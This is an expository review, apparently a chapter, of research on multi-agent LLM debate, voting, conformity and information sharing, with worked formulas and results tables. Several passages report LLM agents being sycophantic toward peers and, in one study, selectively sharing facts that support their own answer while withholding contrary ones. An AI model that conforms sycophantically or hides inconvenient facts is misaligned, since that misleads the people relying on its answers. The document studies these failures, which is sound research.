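If independent answers are valuable, a group might do better to vote before it talks. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared voting with debate, using five agents on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine and common sense. The debates shown here were simultaneous, and every agent could see all the others' answers. The table gives average accuracy.

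| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five agents, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The five agents' vote was more accurate before the debate than after it. The vote after the debate was still more accurate than a single agent, but that benefit came from having five answers, and the debate reduced it.

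For Qwen, this loss comes entirely from arithmetic, where the first vote was right 99 per cent of the time and the vote after two rounds of debate was right 76 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on the other six benchmarks averaged 73.2 per cent without debate and 73.4 per cent with it. For Llama, voting without debate was still about 2.5 percentage points more accurate when arithmetic was excluded. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, did about equally well with and without debate on the two benchmarks it was tested on. It is therefore fairer to conclude from these results that debate adds little than that it does harm.

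Choi, Zhu and Li also give a mathematical reason for expecting no improvement. They treat an agent's belief as an urn of balls, one colour for each possible answer. The agent draws a ball to decide what to say, and after each round it adds one ball for every answer it has read. Suppose the urn contains three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so the agent is right with probability 0.6. If its five neighbours have the same probability of being right, it will on average add three right balls and two wrong ones:

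(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6

If all five neighbours happen to be right in a round, the probability rises to 0.8, and if only one is right, it falls to 0.4. On average it doesn't change, which makes the process a martingale.

Discussion can make a majority vote less accurate even if no agent becomes less accurate. Five independent agents that are each right 60 per cent of the time produce a right majority in 68 per cent of cases. If they talk until they all agree, and their average accuracy stays at 60 per cent, the vote is right only 60 per cent of the time, because all five are now right or wrong together. A discussion where everybody speaks at once can therefore lose accuracy in the same way as a cascade.

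The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore arguments, so a good explanation has the same effect as a bad one. It also assumes that an agent's neighbours are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself.

### Replies to the martingale argument

Several later papers keep the urn model but change one of these assumptions. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents give more weight to confident answers, which tends to raise accuracy if confident agents are more often right. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), agents criticise what they have read before they update, which helps if the criticism favours the right answer. Both proofs depend on these conditions, so the remaining question is how often real agents meet them.

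Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, turn this into something one can count. They divide questions into those where the first vote is right, those where only a minority has the right answer, and those where nobody has it. Then

gain over the vote = minority share × rate of recovery + nobody share × rate of discovery − vote-right share × rate of damage

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the initial vote is right on 70, a minority has the right answer on 15, and nobody has it on the other 15. If debate recovers 40 per cent of the minority answers, finds 10 per cent of the missing ones and spoils 5 per cent of the right votes, the net gain is 6 + 1.5 − 3.5 = 4 questions. If it spoils 12 per cent of the right votes instead, there is a net loss of about one question. Because there are far more right votes to spoil than minority answers to recover, a fairly low rate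 of damage can cancel a high rate of recovery.

The reply shows that debate can beat a vote, but by very little on most of the questions tested. With Qwen3-4B, debates between four agents averaged 74.8 per cent accuracy on eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6 per cent for a vote among 20 independent answers. Most of the difference came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50 per cent and the vote 30 per cent. On the other seven sets, debate averaged 78.3 per cent and the vote 77.5 per cent. An older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, gained little from debate.

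### When agents keep dissent to themselves

A minority with the right answer can persuade the others only if it speaks up. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, work out how much withheld dissent a group can tolerate. In their model, an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability c. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. Agents that state their own view and meet disagreement reconsider, and γ measures how much more likely they are to move to the right answer than away from it.

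If only a few agents have the right answer, their number changes each round by a factor of

1 − c·a + (1 − c)·γ

The second term is the loss from agents that fall silent and come round to the majority, and the third is the gain from open disagreement. The minority grows only if c is below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, with γ at 0.6 and a at 0.5, c* is about 0.55, so a group that starts with a wrong majority can recover only if dissenters stay silent less than 55 per cent of the time.

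To test this, the researchers ran discussions with nine models in August and September 2026. In every round, they recorded each agent's public answer and asked for its private answer in a separate query that the other agents couldn't see. Groups gained less from discussion the further their silence exceeded the critical rate. Forcing agents to always state the majority's answer almost eliminated the gain, which is good evidence that silence was a cause. But forcing them to always state their own answer helped only GPT-4o mini, because the other three models in that test already gave the same answer in public and in private.

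The problem with these other models was that they adopted the majority's answer in private too. Switching off a model's reasoning made this rarer and increased the gain from discussion. That seems to conflict with the song experiment, where reasoning models followed the crowd less. The tasks may explain the difference, because a song's popularity is a matter of taste, whereas an agent solving a problem can use its reasoning to justify the majority's answer.

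The model also underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. Groups recovered when agents revealed facts that the others didn't have, and the model doesn't include such facts because it tracks only right and wrong answers.

### When each agent knows something different

Psychologists study this situation with hidden-profile tasks, in which everyone receives the same misleading facts and each person also gets one fact that nobody else has. The group can identify the right choice only by combining the separate facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks.

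In one task, four agents choose where to send people during a disaster. All of them know that West City has well-stocked hotels across a bridge, that East Town offers shelter beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the driveway to North Hill is the only route left.

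Across 15 models, groups in which each agent had only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups did best, at 67.1 per cent. Weaker groups tended to agree on an option favoured by the facts all members shared, before the unshared facts had come up. The next table gives the results of varying GPT-4.1's instructions on three of the tasks.

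| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 23.3% |
| Agents know that others may have different facts | 36.7% |
| Agents have instructions to share everything | 46.7% |
| One agent has all the facts | 73.3% |

Adding rounds of discussion didn't solve the low accuracy either. Accuracy was 10.8 per cent after five rounds, 23.3 per cent after 15 and 13.3 per cent after 20.

The agents could use the facts once they had them. On 18 tasks, the researchers had a program add everything an agent knew to its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's groups had averaged 55.0 per cent over all 65 tasks, so the size of the improvement depends on the choice of tasks. But both final figures are close to a single agent's accuracy with complete information, so the main problem was that agents failed to share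 what they knew.

Discussion improved accuracy less in larger groups, by 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than one point with seven. The groups worked on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But a larger group also has more ways to fail if it needs every agent's fact. If each agent reveals its fact with probability 0.8, every agent does so in 51 per cent of groups of three and 21 per cent of groups of seven.

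In their own hidden-profile task, Mansuri and colleagues also recorded which facts agents revealed. The reasoning models tended to share facts that supported their current answer and withhold contrary ones. GPT-4o mini, the weaker model, more often shared enough facts to settle the question. It made less use of those facts but still gained more from discussion.

People have the same difficulty. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites 65 studies of human groups, in which members discussed shared facts much more than unique ones. On three HiddenBench tasks, discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4 per cent. The failure rate in everyday discussions should be lower, because HiddenBench is designed to expose the problem. It includes automatically generated tasks only if GPT-4.1 nearly always failed them with partial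 facts and succeeded with all of them.

### When following is the right choice

An agent should follow an earlier speaker who is more likely to be right than it is. Suppose the earlier speaker is right 90 per cent of the time, the agent is right two times in three, and they disagree about A and B. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of the earlier speaker's answer are

9 / 2 = 4.5

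which is a probability of 82 per cent. Here it makes sense to follow even a single speaker. If the earlier speaker is right only 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, and the agent should keep its own answer. This is why letting a strong agent speak first can slightly raise a team's accuracy, as Xu and colleagues found.

Following a majority is sensible when its members answered independently. Choi, Zhu and Li tested a version of debate in which each agent had a 30 per cent chance of adopting the previous round's majority answer. After two rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy was 76.3 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent in the ordinary debate, but still no better than the 76.9 per cent from voting at the start. In a turn-taking discussion, the majority deserves less weight because some of its members may only have repeated the first agent's answer.

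An agent can also follow a reason it can check. Once someone in the card puzzle points out that an odd number with a vowel on its back would break the rule, the others can verify this, and it doesn't matter who noticed it first. The same applies when an earlier message contains a fact the agent lacked, such as the level of the river.

Sometimes the group only needs to settle on one of several good options. If the museum, hiking and budget agents would rate two plans for Saturday equally, accepting the first one proposed saves time without leading to a worse plan.

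In all these cases, an agent can accept the answer and still share what it knows. If the budget agent supports the museum plan but has read that no trains run on Saturday afternoon, it should say so when it agrees, because the other agents can't take this into account unless they know about it.

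## Procedures that reduce repetition and their costs

A developer can try to reduce needless agreement before the agents speak, when choosing the speaking order, when assembling the transcript, in the agents' instructions or in the final vote. But any step that stops an agent from copying a bad proposal can also stop it from learning from a good one.

### Proposals written before the discussion

A program can have every agent write its proposal alone and release the proposals only when all are finished. This is meant to reduce anchoring and conformity among agents that have not yet answered. In the moral dilemmas, for example, GPT-4.1 often adopted Claude's verdict when it read that verdict before answering, but rarely when it had already given its own.

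The leaving present example shows how drafts weaken the effect of speaking order. Suppose the three agents first write down 20, 50 and 80 euros. They then revise simultaneously, giving a weight of 0.7 to the average of the other two figures and 0.3 to their own. They propose 51.50, 50 and 48.50 euros, which average 50 euros, and speaking order has no effect because nobody goes first. If they instead revise in turn, using each other's latest figures, the average is 58.64 euros in the order 20, 50, 80 and 41.36 euros in the reverse order. The gap of about 17 euros is less than half the 40-euro gap without drafts. Revising in turn also favours the last speaker, because the first has already moved towards the others by the time they respond to it.

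Drafts require extra computing. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, one GPT-4o agent used about 700 tokens per question. A vote of five independent answers used 3,500 and was about one percentage point more accurate. Having agents reconsider disputed questions alone added another point and brought the total to 4,469 tokens. Exchanging full reasoning used 7,019 tokens and was no more accurate. *The Cost of Consensus* also favours isolated self-correction over unguided debate among copies of one model.

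A draft can also make an agent stick to a poor answer. An agent that drafts a compromise proposal alone doesn't know what the others want, so the agents could share their preferences before drafting.

### Rotating the speakers

Rotation leaves the advantage of speaking early in place but gives it to a different agent each time. Over all six speaking orders, the average proposal for the leaving present is exactly 50 euros, but any single discussion averages between 30 and 70 euros, depending mainly on which agent speaks first. Rotation therefore suits a system that answers thousands of questions, or a researcher comparing personas. It doesn't help a group with one present to buy, unless the program runs the same discussion in several orders and combines the results.

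With three agents, a simple rotation uses the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each agent speaks once in each position, but B speaks directly after A in two of the three orders, and A never speaks directly after B. This imbalance matters if one model is especially likely to conform to another. Using all six possible orders equally often removes it, and choosing the order at random removes it on average. Rotating the order between rounds of one discussion is less effective than rotating it between discussions, because one agent has already written the first message.

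Rotation also loses some of the benefit of a good speaking order. In *When Order Matters*, Xu and colleagues found that their teams were 2.3 percentage points more accurate when the strong agent spoke first than when it spoke last. Alternating between the two orders would lose half of that gain, so a developer who knows which agent is strongest would do better to let it speak first every time. Xu and colleagues tested only fixed orders, not rotation.

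### Hiding whose answer is whose

Debate prompts usually tell an agent which earlier answer is its own and which came from a peer. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) removed these labels. Five copies of a model first answered a question independently. Each then read its own answer and one peer's, and answered again. When the two answers differed, the researchers counted how often the agent chose the peer's answer, which they call conformity, and how often it repeated its own, which they call obstinacy. They did not test agents that answered again without seeing a peer's answer, so their conformity rate includes changes the agent might have made anyway.

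Their theory extends the urn of coloured balls that Choi, Zhu and Li used to describe debate. The agent starts with b balls for each answer, adds w balls for each answer it reads, and ends with T balls in total. Then

conformity − obstinacy = [(b for peer's answer − b for own) + (w for peer − w for self)] / T

Suppose an agent has three balls for its own answer and two for the peer's. If the labels lead it to add one ball for its own answer and three for the peer's, it chooses the peer's answer with probability 5/9 (56 per cent). Without labels, it adds one ball for each, and the probability falls to 3/7 (43 per cent). Among copies of one model, differences in the starting balls should cancel out over many questions, so any remaining gap should come from the labels.

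With labels, agents running Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions chose the peer's answer 80.0 per cent of the time and their own 19.2 per cent. Without labels, the figures were 51.2 and 48.8 per cent. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, hiding the labels moved agents away from their peers' answers in 18 and narrowed the gap between the two rates in 16. But this didn't always make agents neutral. On the medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B agents went from favouring the peer's answer by 15.1 percentage points to favouring their own by 15.7.

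Hiding the labels also prevented some corrections. For Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions, it made right agents 64.3 per cent less likely to become wrong after reading a wrong peer, and wrong agents 14.9 per cent less likely to become right after reading a right peer. If both situations were equally common, hiding the labels would prevent more errors than corrections, unless corrections had originally been more than four times as likely as new errors.

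All these debates were simultaneous. In the first round of a turn-taking discussion, the second speaker has no earlier answer of its own, so there is no such label to hide. The program could still hide names and groups, but this removes only part of the influence, because the models tested by Soffer and colleagues also followed unlabelled peers. The researchers suggest that models may assume unlabelled participants are human, so omitting a label may itself affect how models respond.

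In a negotiation, hiding who said what also removes useful information. The hiking agent could still read that someone must be home by six and that someone finds the museum too expensive, but it wouldn't know whether these objections came from one participant or two.

### Making the last speaker less agreeable

Xu and colleagues also tried to help the strong agent when it spoke after the two weak ones. They used prompts based on agreeableness, one of the Big Five personality traits. A less agreeable agent had to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and change its answer only if it saw strong counter-evidence. A more agreeable agent had to accommodate the others and lean towards compromise. The table gives changes in percentage points compared with the same speaking order without personality prompts.

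| Prompted agents | Strong agent's influence | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.55 | +1.64 |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.07 | −5.13 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.84 | −2.42 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.76 | −0.02 |
| Strong agent less agreeable, weak agents more | +12.60 | +0.80 |

Prompting the strong agent to be less agreeable recovered almost half of the influence it had lost by speaking last. The team's accuracy rose to 68.08 per cent, slightly below the 68.78 per cent it reached when the strong agent spoke first. The prompt is therefore most useful when a developer can't change the speaking order.

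More influence doesn't always mean better answers, because influence measures whose answer wins, whether or not it is right. The weak agents were sometimes right when the strong one was wrong, and even without prompts the team did better than the strong agent alone. About 45 per cent of questions counted towards the influence measure, so a gain of 9.55 points means the strong agent's answer won on about four more questions in every hundred, while accuracy rose by less than two percentage points.

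When the weak agents were also more agreeable, the strong agent's influence rose by another three points, but accuracy fell by 0.85 points, probably because the weak agents stopped defending some of their correct answers. The best result came from combining a strong agent that resisted bad arguments with weak agents that still made arguments of their own.

Some of these shifts may not come from agreeableness. Xu and colleagues also tested prompts for high and low extraversion, which told agents to present their reasoning assertively or cautiously. Both prompts reduced the influence of whichever side received them by about three to four points. All the main personality prompts listed the same five traits, while the comparison debates had no such list. The list itself may therefore have made agents less influential, which would also explain the 3.76-point shift when the weak agents were made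 more agreeable. A prompt with all five traits set to neutral would test this.

Support was weaker when Xu and colleagues used a simpler prompt that named the trait without telling agents how to behave. They used GPT-4o mini as the weak model and Gemini 3 Flash as the strong one. A less agreeable strong agent gave the highest accuracy of the eight personality settings, at 74.17 per cent, but the same team's results without any personality prompt average 74.43 per cent.

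### The cost of resisting

An instruction to stand firm helps an agent that is right and harms one that is wrong. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (August 2026), by Hussain and Nielbo, measures both effects. They had 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters answer questions alone. The models then answered again after four scripted peers had all named a different answer without giving reasons. The two measures are

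Resistance = right answers kept / all right answers challenged by wrong peers

Receptivity = wrong answers corrected / all wrong answers challenged by right peers

The table shows average results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The first row gives percentages, and the other rows give changes in percentage points.

| Change to the prompt | MMLU, Resistance | MMLU, Receptivity | GPQA, Resistance | GPQA, Receptivity |
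|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.6% | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| One of the four peers names another wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Focus on the question and the facts | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 |
| Act as a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Change only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
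| Work through the question step by step | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

The first five changes required an immediate answer. On a graph of Resistance against Receptivity, they and the unchanged prompt lie close to a single downward-sloping line, which explains between 80 and 90 per cent of the variation on each of three datasets. Hussain and Nielbo hoped that telling the model to change its answer only for a specific reason would improve both measures, but like the other changes, it raised one and lowered the other.

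On MMLU, the instruction to reconsider on the merits lowers Receptivity by almost two points for each point of Resistance it adds. It is therefore worthwhile only if agents with the right answer face peers with the wrong one about twice as often as the reverse.

In a group of equally accurate agents, a lone dissenter is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose five agents choose between two answers, each is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. A given agent is the only one right on 0.6 per cent of questions (0.7 × 0.3⁴) and the only one wrong on 7.2 per cent (0.3 × 0.7⁴). But if one agent is right 90 per cent of the time and the other four only 40 per cent, the strong agent is the only one right on 11.7 per cent of questions and the only one wrong on 0.3 per cent. This fits the personality results, where resistance helped when the strong agent had it and did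 harm when the weak agents did.

The experiment is good evidence that these instructions have a drawback, but it doesn't show that every procedure must share it. The messages from right and wrong peers differed only in the answer they named, so a model that couldn't check the answer itself had no other way to tell them apart. In a real discussion, the peers' reasons might help. In the debates by Choi and colleagues, which included the agents' full responses, hiding the labels reduced new errors much more than it reduced corrections, at least for Qwen2.5-32B.

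Adding a dissenter helped mainly when the dissenter was right. On MMLU, models gave up 22.8 per cent of their right answers for the majority's answer. Having one correct peer among three wrong ones cut this to 15.3 per cent. A dissenter with a different wrong answer made little difference and lowered Resistance in 14 of the 23 models. An agent whose only job is to disagree may therefore add noise without helping other agents keep their right answers.

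Working through the question was the only change that raised both average Resistance and average Receptivity on MMLU, although those gains could be due to chance. The gains were clearer on the 20 subjects whose answers a model can derive, such as mathematics and physics, where Resistance rose by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6. Neither changed reliably on subjects that depend on recall. The researchers divided the subjects this way after seeing the pattern, but an independent rater given only their criterion classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

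However, Hussain and Nielbo had no condition in which the models reasoned step by step without peers. A model that corrects its earlier wrong answer counts as receptive even if it ignored its peers. The gains show that reasoning can improve answers under peer pressure, but it's less clear that it helps models decide which peers to trust. Reasoning also takes far more text, up to 2,048 tokens in this experiment, compared with a single letter in the other conditions.

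### Targeting the agents most likely to follow

If an instruction to resist other agents' answers helps only some agents, a program might give it only to those most at risk. Hao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o. They first considered only agents that had answered correctly and kept their answer when reflecting alone, a selection that used information a real system wouldn't have. Among the fifth of these agents most likely to adopt a wrong answer, a prompt encouraging independence reduced harmful adoption by 13.61 percentage points and raised accuracy by 14.63. Every agent in this group had started with the right answer, so the prompt couldn't keep any of them from correcting a wrong one.

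Hao and colleagues then built a version that doesn't require knowing the right answer. It used features of the agents' first answers to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer. Given one agent that did and one that didn't, it assigned the adopter the higher chance 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the figure for harmful adoption alone was 66 per cent. They gave the independence prompt to the 20 per cent of cases with the highest predicted chance of adoption.

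| Outcome among the targeted fifth | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Right agents adopting a wrong answer | −1.44 |
| Wrong agents adopting the right answer | −2.12 |
| Wrong agents adopting another wrong answer | −5.48 |
| Accuracy | −0.77 |

The prompt reduced both good and bad adoption of other agents' answers. The change in accuracy could be due to chance, since its 95 per cent interval runs from −3.46 to +2.02. Besides predicting which agents will follow others, the program therefore needs a way to check the answers, such as running code or looking up a fact.

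According to *The Cost of Consensus*, *CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) identifies sycophancy as a major cause of the computing cost of debate and proposes a way to optimise prompts against sycophancy. Reaching consensus sooner is an improvement only if the group still listens to agents that are right, so tests of such prompts should measure both Resistance and Receptivity. Promising agents a payoff for correct answers, as in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, doesn't seem to be enough.

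Instructing each speaker to contribute a fact, an objection or an amendment that isn't yet in the transcript would target echoing more directly. The closest evidence comes from HiddenBench, where GPT-4.1 groups became more accurate when told to share everything they knew. But an agent with nothing to add might invent an objection or make a good plan worse just to change it. Letting agents pass, as one of Kikuta's settings does, would reduce that risk.

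### Voting in private

A private final vote addresses normative conformity. It also prevents early votes from influencing later ones if the program collects all ballots before revealing any. Named ballots made some models conform more in the fruit experiment by Bito and colleagues, so secret ballots should reduce conformity in those models.

If an earlier speaker has convinced an agent, or anchored its idea of a reasonable plan, a private vote won't remove that influence. Mansuri and colleagues compared models' public and private answers and found that most of the models already gave the same answer in both. A private vote would probably change little for those models.

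Wu and Ito, in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, argue for a related arrangement in which agents exchange information but decide independently. They expect the diversity this preserves to help a group explore new strategies and cope with sudden changes. Their argument is about changing environments, and they don't compare secret with public ballots.

Giving the decision to a judge doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) varied how sycophantic debaters and judges were and found that each role could cause its own failures. It recommends balancing disagreement with cooperation instead of making every agent resist.

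A secret ballot also hides useful objections. If the budget agent publicly accepts the museum plan and privately votes against it, the others learn that the plan failed but not that the ticket was too expensive. The program could ask for a reason with each ballot, release the reasons without names, and then run another round of proposals.

### Testing the procedures on compromises

None of the studies here tests these procedures as remedies for repeated compromise proposals. Kikuta's trip-planning experiment comes closest, because each persona spoke in each position. That balanced the positions across meetings, but it didn't test whether rotation improved any one meeting. Elena gave in even though the prompt warned against following others. Without meetings that omit the warning, we can't tell whether the warning helped other participants.

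To test each procedure directly, an experimenter could give the museum, hiking and budget agents a list of everyone's wishes and run the Saturday discussion with and without the procedure. The experimenter should count repetitions and also score how well the final plans suit all three personas, because agents that reject every good compromise would also repeat each other less.
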